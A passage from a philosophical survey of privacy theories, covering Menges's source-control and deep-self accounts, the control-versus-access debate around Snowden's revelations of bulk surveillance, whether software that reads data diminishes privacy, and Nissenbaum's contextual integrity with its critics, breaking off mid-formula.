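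A more practical weakness is that Menges's account doesn't explain what makes someone the "right kind of source." Suppose a company designs its sign-up page so skilfully that people come to want to share their contacts and feel good about wanting it. They fit the illustration with two levels of desire, but it is far from clear that they are the right kind of source of the resulting flow. Manipulation has been a problem for theories of responsibility for decades, and it is also a problem for source control. Menges does think that privacy requires a weaker kind of control than responsibility does. Philosophers debate whether anyone could be responsible in a deterministic universe, but they don't doubt that people could have informational privacy in one.

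### The deep self

In *The right to privacy and the deep self*, Menges (2024) discusses the right to privacy and drops the two levels of desire because they require too much reflection. He gives the example of a three-year-old with chickenpox who loves being nursed by her grandfather but has never considered whether to endorse this desire. If information about her may flow only when she has endorsed the relevant desire, then, implausibly, her father infringes her right by telling her grandfather that she is ill. Denying that small children have a right to privacy would not help, because then posting naked photographs of them would not infringe their privacy rights.

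Menges therefore looks for something that small children have too. Zeta wants a bicycle because she wants eco-friendly transport, which would help fight climate change. She wants to fight climate change to leave future generations a world worth living in, and she wants to leave them such a world for its own sake. Menges calls a desire at the end of such a chain *intrinsic*. A person's *deep self* is the set of her stable intrinsic desires, and she may not be aware of all of them.

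On the resulting account, a person has a right to privacy about a piece of information if and only if others have an obligation to her not to make that information flow unless the flow expresses her deep self and does not conflict with it. A flow expresses her deep self when one of her stable intrinsic desires helps to cause it in the right way, and conflicts with her deep self when it frustrates such a desire. Stronger reasons can outweigh the obligation, and she can waive it.

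Menges's account needs both conditions. If colleagues listen at a keyhole and learn about a man's hard childhood, they infringe his right even if he has no deep desire that they not know, because none of his desires led them to find out. In another case, Yella wants to fight discrimination against homosexuals and would therefore like to make her own homosexuality public, but she also deeply wants not to become a victim of that discrimination. A friend who tells others in order to help her cause acts on one of her desires but frustrates the other, and so infringes her right.

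The right covers a fact about a person only when it is valuable to her that her deep self be the source of the fact's flow to others. This value can be instrumental, as when a secret protects her from harm, or it can lie in what the flow means or what it shows about how others regard her. The right normally doesn't cover the fact that someone has two hands, but it would in a country that forced people with two hands to fight in an unjust war.

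Menges argues that this account differs from consent because people can waive a right on a whim, for instance by letting someone kiss them, whereas the deep self is stable. To argue that ordinary wishes aren't enough for privacy, he imagines that a lightning strike temporarily removes a man's deep desire to keep a love affair secret and makes him wish that everyone knew. A friend who knows that the wish will pass, and tells everyone anyway, seems to infringe the man's right. Menges concedes that this argument is not conclusive.

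A more serious problem is that the account sometimes permits people to speak without asking. Suppose a man knows that his friend deeply wants her family to know about her illness, and tells them for that reason. Her desire helps to cause the flow of information, and the flow need not frustrate any of her other desires, so he seems to respect her right. Yet many people would think he should have asked her first. The kissing example supports this, since knowing that someone deeply wants a kiss is not the same as having permission. Menges could reply that people often want to break such news themselves. In one of his examples, Xenia's brother tells their parents that she is pregnant before she can, which deprives the news of a special meaning. But not everyone has that desire, and asking still seems necessary when they don't.

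The account also fits friends and relatives better than companies. The company that runs the patients' forum doesn't know what Heron fundamentally cares about, and to find out it would have to study her even more closely than the broker does. When someone's deep desires are unknown, Menges recommends not passing on protected information without sufficient reason to believe that doing so would express those desires. This is sensible, but it means that a large data holder will nearly always have to rely on people waiving the right. In practice people do this by ticking boxes, which is a poor way to find out what they want.

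### Collection, use, transfer and deletion

Most of these definitions concern who gets hold of information. Moore's also covers its use, and people who ask for control over their data often want to be able to delete it too. When an organisation keeps a record, it helps to distinguish control over its collection, use, transfer to others, and deletion.

Before Heron posts, she has a good deal of control over collection because she can choose not to write about her hands. Zuckerberg's remark is about this kind of control. Once the company has stored the post, she can control only what she writes next. Even at the start her control was incomplete, since the site also logs when she writes. As WACC's *Temporal selves under siege* argues, control over raw data offers little protection against what algorithms infer from it.

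Control over later use is the easiest kind to overlook. The company can run software over Heron's post to decide which advertisements to show her without passing the information to anyone. Such use falls largely outside both accounts based on the flow of information and negative control, which is about access. Heron can object if the company breaks its own terms, but she can't stop it from doing so and would probably never find out.

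The accounts handle onward transfer better. When the company sells Heron's post to the broker, she isn't the source of the information flow, and the sale probably doesn't express any deep desire of hers. Menges distinguishes the control people have while telling someone something from the control they have afterwards, which fits Heron's case. She may have been fully in control when she pressed the button, but from then on any member could copy the post and the company could sell it. Complaining to the company after the sale doesn't get the post back from the broker.

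Control over deletion depends on the company that holds the information, even though many sites have a delete button and the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in certain cases. When Heron presses the button, she can see that the post has vanished from the page but not whether it survives in a backup. Pressing it also does nothing to copies that other organisations already hold.

Once the data are stored, Heron's remaining control is mostly the ability to withhold new information and to tell the old information to anyone else she likes. She has at best claims over its use, transfer and deletion, and these are effective only if the data holder cooperates or a regulator applies pressure. The exception is a service that stores data in a form only the user can decrypt, but a forum can't work that way because other members have to read the posts. Her position resembles that of the stolen car's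 owner, who keeps a right of control but can't exercise it. The owner will notice that the car is gone, but Heron may not notice that the company has sold her post, because she still has it.

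## Whether data that nobody reads takes away privacy

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ were collecting internet and telephone data in bulk. The agencies stored the data for analysts to search later, but no human looked at most of it. Millions of people were therefore in roughly the same position as Heron if the forum company keeps her post and no employee opens it.

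US Senator Rand Paul and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, called this mass collection of data an invasion of privacy. The journalist Steven Levy talked to NSA officials and concluded that they saw "no privacy threat in collecting massive amounts of information". *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (Macnish, 2018) suggests that the two sides were using different definitions. On the control account, the agencies had invaded the privacy of everyone whose data they took, while on the access account they had invaded the privacy only of those whose data somebody looked at.

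### The diary in the coffee shop

The access account is the less popular of the two. In a well-known version from 1980, the Israeli legal scholar Ruth Gavison argued that privacy depends on how much others know about us, how much physical access they have to us and how much attention they pay us. In Macnish's version, which concerns information, we don't lose privacy merely because someone could access that information.

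His main example is the forgotten diary that Lundgren used against the control account. Macnish makes the owner a public figure with something to hide, and distinguishes four versions of what happens when he comes back to the coffee shop and finds a stranger with it:

- The stranger has kept the diary shut and hands it back. The owner has lost neither privacy nor security.
- She has read it out of curiosity, but lies about this and never uses what she learned. He has lost privacy and nothing else.
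- She has read it and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. He has lost both.
- She has not read it, but she can tell from his face that it contains something embarrassing, so she pretends to have read it and demands £100,000 anyway. He has lost security but no privacy.

The owner loses control of the diary in all four versions but loses privacy in only two. Macnish concludes that control is neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy. The four versions support only the first claim, that control is not necessary, because they show that people can keep their privacy without it. To show that people can have control without privacy, he needs a different kind of case, such as Parent's example of a woman who tells a friend everything.

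Macnish thinks the fourth version is worse for the owner than the second, so seizing control of information can do more harm than violating privacy. That seems right about the diary, but blackmail is wrong whatever the blackmailer is holding, and nobody accused the NSA of blackmailing the whole population. His argument about risk applies much better to the agencies. It draws on the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, who asks of any risk who decides to take it, who benefits and who suffers if it goes badly. While the owner has his diary, he is the answer to all three questions, just as a celebrity couple are when they can sell their wedding photographs or keep them private. Once a stranger has the diary, she makes the decision and would get the money, while he would be harmed if it went badly. Wolff thinks bankers were in the stranger's position before the crash of 2007–08, when they gambled with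 other people's money.

The owner also can't tell whether the stranger has read the diary, so he would be prudent to act as if she has. Macnish compares this to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison, in which inmates behave because they never know whether the guard is watching. People who worry that the state has read their messages may stay away from lawful demonstrations, as the German judges conjectured in the census case.

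Macnish accepts the agencies' definition of privacy but not their conclusion that bulk collection is harmless. He calls privacy a "red herring" in this debate because the agencies can truthfully reply that they read very little. One weakness of his view is that people feel insecure only once they know about the collection, so this part of the harm mostly began when Snowden spoke to the press. Before that there was only the risk, and a well-run agency could argue that the risk was small.

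### Inness's objections

Julie Inness raised three objections to the access account in the 1990s, and Macnish answers each of them.

Inness argued first that the account makes privacy morally neutral, although people talk about "enjoying" it. Robinson Crusoe has complete privacy on his island, but it would be odd for him to thank his rescuer for ending it. Macnish replies that Inness wrongly takes the account to cover every fact about a person. A rescuer who sees that Crusoe has grown a beard learns nothing private. This doesn't fully answer the example, because Crusoe also has private thoughts that nobody on the island knows. But Macnish could accept that Crusoe has more privacy than he wants, since Macnish argues that privacy isn't always good. It also helps people plan robberies and beat their spouses.

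Inness's second objection was that the account makes shared privacy impossible. Someone who lets a trusted friend read a personal letter would say she has included the friend in her private realm, not that she has less privacy. Macnish answers that a couple's conversation can be private with respect to everyone else. He thinks showing someone a letter does take away some privacy, but that people don't call it a loss because they care more about the intimacy they gain.

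The third objection bears most directly on bulk collection. Inness complained that the access account treats real violations as threats. In one of her cases, a woman notices someone trying to listen to her conversation and drags her friend into a closet. Inness says the woman would shout "You are invading my privacy", not "You are threatening my privacy". Macnish thinks that people in her position choose the phrase with more impact. He compares her to a guest at a crowded party who postpones a private conversation because someone is standing nearby. The guest wouldn't say that the bystander had violated the privacy of the conversation.

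The comparison is not very convincing, because the eavesdropper has done something wrong and the bystander at the party has not. In a better example from Macnish, a spy points a laser microphone at a couple's window, but they suspect this and play music against the glass. He says the spy wrongs them by trying to violate their privacy, but does not succeed. The best-known test case for the control account also raises the question of whether this description is right.

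### The tapped telephone

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt describe a man, Smith, who taps his neighbour Jones's telephone with a device that lets him listen in without violating any property rights. Jones doesn't know about the tap, and he is on holiday for several months, so there are no calls for Smith to hear. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt think Smith clearly violates Jones's right to privacy. Their control account implies this, because Smith is responsible for taking away Jones's negative control. The access account implies that Smith doesn't violate that right, because it requires that someone actually access the information.

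An access theorist could reply that Smith does learn that Jones isn't using his telephone. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt answer that Smith would still have violated the right if the device had broken down and he had learned nothing.

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt admit that the case may look rigged, since it contains no access, but say they know of no equally strong case for the other side. One candidate is Thomson's example of a neighbour who invents an X-ray device that can see through walls. He violates no right until he points it at somebody's house. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt agree, and say their account explains this, because people lose negative control only when someone tries to gain access. The other candidate is the diary. They think the stranger violates no right because the owner lost control through his own forgetfulness, not because the diary stayed unopened. To show this, they imagine a storm that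 blows a diary out of a bag. A pedestrian who picks it up to help can't avoid reading some of it, and he violates no right either.

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt conclude that the NSA violates people's right to privacy by storing their data, even if no employee ever looks at it. This is hard to reconcile with what they say about the X-ray device. An agency with an unread message in its database can look whenever it likes but has not yet tried, just like the neighbour before he points the device at a house. They could reply that intercepting the message was already an attempt, as tapping the telephone was. That is plausible for the NSA, but the forum company intercepted nothing and only kept the post Heron sent it. So even the control account seems to imply that an agency violates a right when it intercepts messages, but a company does not when it stores what people give it, although both can read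 what they have at any time.

### Collapse and convergence

Mainz later turned against the control account, at least as a theory of what privacy is, because under the repaired definition people lose negative control only if someone actually gets the information. He doesn't claim that control and access theorists would then have the same reasons for their verdicts, but he thinks an access theorist can insist that the access explains the loss.

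The repair also appears to undermine the telephone case. Under the repair, people keep control when an attempt to get their information fails by chance, for example because lightning kills the snoop just before he gets it. Jones's holiday is also a matter of chance, so he seems to keep his negative control. Mainz now finds it more intuitive that Smith only attempts to violate Jones's right, as Macnish says of the spy with the microphone.

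Menges's source control account does not collapse in this way, so Mainz gives a separate argument against it. In an invented town, outsiders tap every brick house against the residents' will. All the residents then choose to move into houses of thin glass. The same outsiders now stand in the street, where they and any passer-by can see and hear everything. If the residents are the right kind of source of this information, the account implies that they gained privacy by moving, which is very hard to believe. Railton's lecture raises the same problem, but here people's whole domestic lives are on display.

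Asgarinia (2023), in *Convergence of the source control and actual access accounts of privacy*, argues that no dispute remains between the two accounts, because properly revised versions of them agree on every case. The first revision is to the source control account. Suppose Annabel donates DNA to a study of a common disease, and a researcher works out from it that she has a rare disorder she wanted to keep private. On Asgarinia's reading of Menges, Annabel loses no privacy because she willingly supplied the DNA. On the revised version, she does lose privacy, because the researcher inferred something against her wishes. The second revision restricts the access account to information that the person intends to keep private, or that the other party has reason to think she intends to keep private.

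| Case | Source control, original | Access, original | Both, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner of a diary invites a stranger to read an entry | No loss | Loss | No loss |
| The wind blows a diary open and a pedestrian reads some of it | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| The researcher finds a gene linked to the common disease | No loss | Loss | No loss |
| The researcher finds Annabel's rare disorder | No loss | Loss | Loss |
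| A stranger keeps a forgotten diary shut | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| A visitor reads a diary and learns whom its owner has been seeing | Loss | Loss | Loss |

Macnish would probably not accept what this agreement requires, because he thinks that showing a friend a letter does take away some privacy. The agreement may also be incomplete. Suppose a man secretly hopes that his housemate will read his diary, and the housemate reads it believing that the man would hate this. The revised access account implies a loss of privacy, because the housemate had reason to think that the contents were private. The revised source control account seems to imply no loss, because nobody learned anything against the man's wishes.

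The row about the unopened diary is the important one for bulk collection, and even the original accounts agree on it. Menges holds that information has not flowed until someone accesses the data and learns something from them. So a leading defender of control and a leading defender of access both deny that the agencies reduced the privacy of people whose messages nobody read.

### A right to more than privacy

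If unread data leave privacy intact, an objection to collecting them must rest on something else, and the right to privacy is an obvious candidate. In *New book* (2024), a summary of *The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance*, Véliz proposes a hybrid account that uses access to explain what privacy is and when people lose it, and control to explain the right to privacy and its violation. For Véliz, people have privacy when they remain "personally unaccessed", but their right is to *robust* privacy. This right requires that others leave them unaccessed and would still do so if circumstances were different in relevant ways.

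This explains several of the cases well. The stranger who keeps the diary shut takes away no privacy. Smith can violate Jones's right to privacy without reducing Jones's privacy, because he hears nothing while Jones is on holiday but would have heard everything if Jones had come home early. An agency can do the same if its analysts would read a message as soon as its sender interested them.

It is hard to say which circumstances are relevant. Reiman's point about burglars applies here too, and a hospital's database administrator could probably open any patient's file. If those possibilities count, nearly everyone's right is violated nearly all the time. If they don't count because laws and professional rules make them unlikely, an agency with strict rules can say the same about its analysts. The hybrid account therefore needs a standard for adequate safeguards. Without one, we can use it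 to explain why bulk collection could violate a right, but not to decide whether a particular programme does.

### Machines as readers

The data did not go entirely unread, because the agencies' computers searched them for key words and phrases. Macnish notes at the end of his article that he has assumed a human reader. If an automated search also counts as access, even the access account implies "a gross violation of privacy" that includes everyone whose data the computers searched. According to Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger's Robot*, officials instead suggested that machines protected privacy, because only the suspects the machines picked out would come to human attention.

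Soifer and Elliott (2014), in *Nonstandard Observers and the Nature of Privacy*, argue that some observers affect privacy differently from ordinary human beings because of our interest in how others see us. Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, give the example of a neighbour's cat. Most people don't much mind if the cat watches them go about their day, but they would mind if its owner did. People choose what to reveal to influence how others perceive them, and they learn about themselves from the reactions, as when someone who wants to seem witty finds that nobody laughs at her jokes. A cat can't attach that kind of meaning to what it sees.

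Elliott and Soifer think that AI systems are more like the cat than its owner. On their view, if only software processes someone's data, that person's privacy is at risk, because a human might look at the data later, but it has not yet been reduced. They distinguish this interest in privacy from "security interests", meaning interests in not being harmed by the use of information. Software can damage security interests without any human forming an opinion, for instance by lowering someone's credit rating so that they can't get a mortgage.

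The comparison with a cat is less convincing now that a language model can read Heron's post, describe what she seems to be afraid of and answer questions about her. Elliott and Soifer could still deny that the model perceives her in the way that matters, since she has no reason to care about its opinion of her. But Heron might care a great deal about how an insurer's software assesses her, because of the consequences. Elliott and Soifer would count that as a security interest. Their position is consistent, but it excludes from privacy nearly everything people fear from large data holders.

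Kerr argues that machines can diminish privacy even if they are not conscious. He rejects a view he finds in the judge Richard Posner, who wrote that computer searches don't invade privacy because "search programs are not sentient beings". Kerr relies on philosophers who treat privacy as a relation between a person, a fact about her and someone who might come to know it. On their view, the more the observer knows, the less privacy she has. Some of them add that well-founded true beliefs also reduce privacy to some degree, even if they fall short of full knowledge.

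Kerr then argues that software can have such beliefs. On the theory of knowledge he uses, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain why the process is reliable. One philosopher's example is another cat, which knows a bird when it sees one but can't give a reason to trust its eyes. Kerr imagines a woman with cocoa-butter lotion, zinc and magnesium supplements and a large bag in her shopping cart. A person who correctly concludes that she is pregnant has reduced her privacy. The American retailer Target used an algorithm that drew this kind of conclusion from purchases to advertise to pregnant women, and Kerr sees no reason to treat the algorithm differently from the person. The algorithm can also act on its conclusion without anybody at the company knowing.

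A familiar objection to this theory of knowledge is that it implies that thermometers have knowledge, since they are very reliable. One could require that an observer recognise its own reliability, but Kerr notes that this might also exclude small children and puppies. A more serious problem for ethics is that his view makes losses of privacy extremely common. A spam filter reliably forms something like beliefs about every message it sorts, so it presumably diminishes the privacy of everyone who writes or receives email, yet hardly anyone objects. Kerr claims only that machines can diminish privacy, not that they wrong anyone by doing so. But if he is right, we can conclude very little about whether someone has a complaint from the fact that software has reduced her privacy.

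*Algorithms and the Privacy Torts* (Nielsen, 2025) surveys recent American consumer lawsuits over wrongs such as intrusion and public disclosure. Courts generally accept that a company can commit these wrongs through its software, but they are more sceptical when a plaintiff argues that software was the audience for a disclosure. Nielsen summarises this as "legally algorithms can act but not see". Using an algorithm also doesn't in itself make conduct more or less offensive.

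The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about audiences in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly labelled thousands of people as potential terrorists in its files. The Court rejected most of their claims because those people could not show that any third party had seen the reports. Requiring an audience makes sense when the wrong is exposing someone to the public. It works less well if a broker sends its estimate about Heron directly to an insurer's software, which rejects her before any human has seen it.

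### Which disagreements matter to a data holder

The dispute about whether unread data take away privacy is largely about words. Macnish says they don't, but he still thinks bulk collection may be worse than a violation of privacy. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt say bulk collection violates a right. The agencies could not meet either objection just by promising to read little of the data. It also makes little practical difference whether Smith violated Jones's right or only tried to, since he should remove the device either way.

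People disagree about what safeguards can achieve. If collecting data is wrong because of the risk and fear it creates, an agency can make it less wrong by encrypting the data, restricting searches, recording who looks at what and deleting old files. With good enough safeguards, the remaining risk might be worth taking. But if intercepting someone's messages already infringes her right, safeguards don't remove the infringement, and the agency needs a sufficient reason to take her data in the first place. The forum company's position is easier to defend because Heron gave it her post. Still, keeping the post for ten years after she has left the site puts her at risk from leaks and curious employees, and does nothing for her.

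The question about machines matters even more, because companies can easily take humans out of the process. If only human readers count, a company could answer every privacy complaint by having software do all the reading. That wouldn't help Heron if the software rejected her application, and she might be worse off, since an employee could have noticed a mistake. We can see the problem without settling whether software perceives or believes anything. A rule about what employees may look at would treat a spam filter that keeps no record of what it read the same as software that gives Heron a score and sends it to insurers. The filter changes almost nothing for the people whose messages it sorts, but the score may affect Heron for years.

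## Privacy as information flowing where it should

A spam filter and the software that scores Heron could read the same words, but they differ in where the results go and what happens to her there. Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech, has built a theory of privacy called *contextual integrity* on differences of this kind. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) says she thinks people mostly want information to flow appropriately, which often means that it should be shared. She denies that the right to privacy is a right to control personal information or to limit who can get at it. On her theory, a practice preserves privacy if the flows of information it creates conform to the legitimate norms of their social setting, and otherwise violates it.

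The theory differs from its rivals even in ordinary cases. When Heron's physician reads her file, the access account implies that she loses some privacy, though for a good reason. Nissenbaum would say she loses none, because patients' files ought to reach their physicians. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) objects that people who talk about trading privacy for security or convenience already assume that privacy means stopping information. On her view, an appropriate flow involves no loss of privacy, so there is nothing to trade. The theory therefore depends heavily on its account of what makes a flow appropriate.

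### Norms and their five parameters

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) starts from the political philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that societies should distribute different goods, such as medical care and political office, by different principles. It applies this idea to information. In Nissenbaum's view, social life consists of distinct settings, such as health care, education and friendship, each with its own roles, activities and purposes, and its own norms about who may tell what to whom. Some of these norms are laws, but many are unwritten, such as the norm that friends don't repeat what they hear about each other's marriages. Other norms require disclosure, as when a landlord asks prospective tenants about their finances.

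A setting in this sense depends on what people are doing, not where they are. Two surgeons in a hospital corridor are in a medical setting when they discuss a patient's scan, but not when they discuss a divorce.

According to Nissenbaum, a complete norm specifies five parameters:

- The *sender* passes the information on.
- The *recipient* gets it.
- The *subject* is the person it describes.
- The *type of information* might be symptoms, grades or a salary.
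- The *transmission principle* is the condition under which the information may pass from sender to recipient.

In her example from US health privacy rules, an organisation may disclose psychotherapy notes to a patient only if the patient's psychiatrist approves first. The organisation is the sender, and the patient is both subject and recipient. The transmission principle is the psychiatrist's approval, so the patient's consent is not enough.

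Consent is the best-known transmission principle, but there are many others, including confidentiality, reciprocity, sale, legal compulsion and a judge's warrant. Nissenbaum thinks consent suits some settings, such as an app for friends, but not others. Taxpayers have to reveal their earnings whether or not they consent, and this doesn't violate their privacy.

A change in any one parameter can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained data that Facebook had gathered. Nissenbaum points out that people were angry about who had received the data, as well as about the lack of consent.

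### Three readers of the same post

The norms of Heron's forum are unwritten, but members presumably describe their experiences to get advice from other patients, and give advice in return. Suppose three parties obtain her post: a fellow patient, a physician who joined under a false name to study how patients describe their symptoms, and an advertiser that buys posts from the company.

| Parameter | Fellow patient | Physician under an invented name | Advertiser |
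|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Heron | Heron | The forum company |
| Recipient | Someone with the same illness | A researcher posing as a patient | A business that sells to patients |
| Subject | Heron | Heron | Heron |
| Type of information | Symptoms, and what her employer doesn't know | The same | The same |
| Transmission principle | Mutual disclosure among patients | Disclosure under a false impression | Sale |

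Nissenbaum's evaluation begins by comparing each flow with the established norm. The fellow patient's reading conforms to it, while the physician's and the advertiser's breach it, even though the subject and the type of information are the same in all three cases. A physician could appropriately learn about Heron's hands if she showed the same post to her neurologist at an appointment, under the ordinary rules of medical confidentiality.

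A breach creates only a presumption against the new flow. The evaluator then compares the new flow with the old norm, considering the interests of everyone affected, general ethical and political values such as freedom and fairness, and the purposes of the setting itself. The appeal to purposes is the distinctive part of this test. One could indefinitely weigh patients' embarrassment against employers' interest in hiring healthy people or marketers' interest in finding customers for a new drug. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie to their physicians or stop seeing them, which defeats the purpose of medicine. The same purpose can count against a patient's wishes, as when public health officials need medical information to contain a disease.

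The forum exists so that patients can help one another live with an illness. The physician's study might serve that purpose if it improves treatment, though it would do less damage if the physician announced it and asked for volunteers. The advertiser's purchase seems to serve it less well, since members who expect advertisements about their symptoms, perhaps on a screen at work, will probably write less openly. The company could reply that the forum wouldn't exist without the money from these sales. The strength of that reply depends on whether the forum could survive on other income, and filling in the five parameters doesn't answer that.

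### How people judge "sensitive" information

Applying the theory requires knowing what the norms are, which Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) investigated experimentally in *Measuring Privacy*. They wanted to explain why people say in surveys that they are deeply worried about privacy, but then sign up for loyalty schemes and fill in forms on one website after another. Sceptics infer that people don't care very much, but Martin and Nissenbaum suspected that the survey questions were at fault. If respondents are asked how "sensitive" health information is, without being told who would receive it or why, they have to imagine those details.

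Martin and Nissenbaum therefore used a factorial vignette survey, in which respondents rate short descriptions of situations. Researchers vary the details systematically to separate the influence of each one. Martin and Nissenbaum varied who received the information and how the recipient used it, and asked 569 respondents to rate how well each vignette met their privacy expectations. They also repeated key parts of older surveys, including Alan Westin's division of the public into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned".

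Whether a use of sensitive information met people's expectations depended heavily on who received the information and what they used it for, and relatively little on which of Westin's categories people belonged to. Even the "unconcerned" judged, on average, that the vignettes did not meet their expectations, and people in all the categories had a similar idea of what violates privacy. This weakens the case for relying on individual choice on the grounds that people want very different things. Martin also found support for contextual integrity in a larger survey about mobile devices, in which 1,915 respondents rated 77,480 vignettes.

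These results are good evidence against classifying information as sensitive or harmless regardless of where it goes. They are weaker evidence about the paradox, because rating a vignette is still answering a survey, and respondents give up nothing by doing it.

The experiment also varied use, which isn't one of the five parameters. Anupam Datta, who has worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, has urged her to add it, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". One reason is that companies can buy each other. If an insurer bought the company behind Heron's forum, it would acquire her post even if the law prohibited the two firms from exchanging data. A use parameter would also cover what the forum company itself does with old posts.

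### "Public is public"

Nissenbaum developed the theory partly to answer a common argument for collecting data: other shoppers can see what is in a woman's cart, and anyone may look up public records about her, so she has no complaint if a data broker gathers the same facts. By this reasoning, an AI developer would be free to copy whatever it finds on the open web. Nissenbaum (1998) discusses the issue as "privacy in public".

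She replies that the argument is based only on the type of information and leaves out the other parameters. A broker is a different recipient from a fellow shopper. Ten people who each glance into the cart on a different day don't learn much, but one company that records all ten visits may learn a good deal. A camera in a public square changes the transmission principle, because people can normally see who is looking at them but can't see who is behind the camera. Putting court records online has a similar effect, because a curious neighbour who once had to go to the courthouse and ask for a file can now search for a name from home.

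Hartzog (2019) disputes the argument's premise in *The Public Information Fallacy*. "Public" has no settled definition in law or policy, so it can't serve as a "permission slip" for surveillance. Heron's forum is an example, because it is unclear whether a page is public if anyone can read it after a two-minute registration.

People also seem to have expectations about records that are public by any definition. In *Privacy of Public Data*, Martin and Nissenbaum challenge the division of information into private and public. Nissenbaum cites their research as evidence that people have strong expectations even about who may learn whether they voted. In *Sunlight or sunburn*, Munson found a tension between privacy and transparency in American attitudes to putting records of campaign contributions and real estate transactions online.

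Combining harmless facts can also produce a damaging one. Ruth Gavison tells a story in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him was a murderer. Another guest says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who hears both remarks can work out that the guest is a murderer, which neither remark reveals alone. Comparing a list of welfare recipients with a list of federal employees can expose fraud in the same way. The US Congress was worried enough about such matching to pass a law about it in 1988.

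Nissenbaum argues that legitimately holding separate facts about someone does not entitle a company to use every conclusion it draws from them, although companies often assume it does. If a shop infers a customer's pregnancy from her purchases, as Target did, the norms about pregnancy apply to that conclusion. Those norms may sometimes even justify restricting what the shop does with the list of purchases.

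This shows that collecting public information can breach a norm, but not that it is usually wrong. A journalist who compiles court records to expose a negligent surgeon also changes the recipient and combines scattered facts, and most people would want her to go ahead. The parameters don't distinguish her from the broker very well. Doing so requires comparing the purposes of the two collections.

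### Contested, unjust and shifting norms

The sociologist James Rule doubts that such comparisons have definite answers. In *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* (2019), he argues that conscientious analysts who agree on all the facts may still reach different conclusions, because they have to apply notions such as fairness and democracy, whose meanings are disputed.

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis asks what would happen if judges adopted the theory. Nissenbaum has compared a search engine to a public library, which keeps its readers' borrowing records confidential. This comparison seems to imply that Google shouldn't pass on search histories. But when Diamantis took his son to get a library card, the library asked for a driver's license. If Google is like a library, it could apparently demand identification before anyone runs a search. Google might also argue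 that its users are consumers of a service rather than library readers, and advertisers might describe them in yet another way.

Nissenbaum has a fair answer to the library card example. Libraries identify borrowers mainly to get their books back, and a search engine lends nothing. But a judge would have to decide which purposes matter, and Diamantis expects companies to win many such disputes because they can pay for better lawyers and more experts. The claim that selling posts keeps the forum alive is the kind of argument he has in mind. He doesn't say that any rival theory would do better, although he notes that a theory based on consent at least makes some cases easy, because under it a company violated privacy if it never disclosed the practice.

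Norms may be unjust even when everybody agrees on what they are. Nissenbaum favours established norms by default because she thinks they usually reflect a settled compromise between different interests. She admits that critics may find this naive, since many practices are established because they suit powerful people. Beate Roessler and Judith DeCew's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea of a private sphere to Aristotle's household, which he saw as a natural domain of subjection, and notes that almost all recent theories treat the boundary between private and public as set by convention. The feminist objection about violence in the home therefore applies to contextual integrity as well as to Scanlon's zones. One of Nissenbaum's examples, the norm that people don't ask co-workers about their salaries, can help an employer hide that it pays women less.

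Contextual integrity doesn't require anyone to defend such norms. An employee who circulates a list of salaries breaches one, and the later stage of the evaluation could well find that she was right to, because the list makes pay fairer. But if nobody breaches the norm, nothing prompts an evaluation. Diamantis quotes the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who worries that technologies can reinforce injustice without violating any established norm, and that such cases "remain under the radar". Nissenbaum could reply that anyone may evaluate a norm even when no new practice threatens it. That seems right, but it gives the presumption in favor of established norms a smaller role.

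Gradual change is harder to deal with. Spencer (2002), in *Erosion of Privacy*, argues that a legal test based on current expectations lets privacy disappear in small steps, because people get used to each step and forget that they once had more. Diamantis adds that judges' mistakes would accumulate toward less privacy. If a court wrongly forbids a practice, the company can alter a detail and try again, but if a court wrongly permits one, people come to expect it and later judges will treat that expectation as the norm. Nissenbaum conceded in 2010 that her theory seems to provide "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice".

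The survey on sensitive information gives some reason to think norms are harder to change than this. Companies had already been trading in personal data for years, yet even "unconcerned" respondents said the vignettes fell short of their expectations. People can know that something happens all the time and still think it breaks a rule. This might not be true of a generation that grew up with it. If patients come to accept advertisers on every health site, the best remaining objection is probably the one based on purposes, because patients will still need somewhere to describe their symptoms frankly.

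### Practices without precedent

Some practices are too new to have norms. Nissenbaum used to recommend finding an older setting that resembles the new one, as she did when she compared search engines to libraries. By 2019 she accepted that many flows have no reasonable precursor. She now thinks an evaluator can describe such a flow with the five parameters and then consider interests, values and purposes directly. This is sensible, but without a norm there is no presumption for or against the flow, so the judgement depends entirely on the values that Rule expects people to disagree about.

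Describing the flow can be difficult too. Mouse clicks, motion detector signals and raw GPS coordinates mean almost nothing until somebody analyses them, so no setting has a norm for them as a type of information. Nissenbaum considers this a greater challenge to her theory than ordinary inference. Heron's login times are a mild example.

Researchers who want computers to enforce privacy norms have to write them in a formal language. The five parameters help because a program can check each transfer against a list of permitted combinations. The evaluation of purposes is much harder to formalize. In a 2017 review that Diamantis cites, Nissenbaum and two co-authors looked at computer science papers that used contextual integrity and found that none had based its technical contribution on the theory's normative side.

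A recent attempt to formalise the right to privacy leaves out the setting altogether. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, use a logic with operators for duty, action and knowledge. Suppose that *p* is a fact about Heron (*h*), and that a broker (*b*) owes it to her not to know *p*. In their notation one could write this as

$$O_{b \to h}\, E_b\, \neg K_b\, p$$

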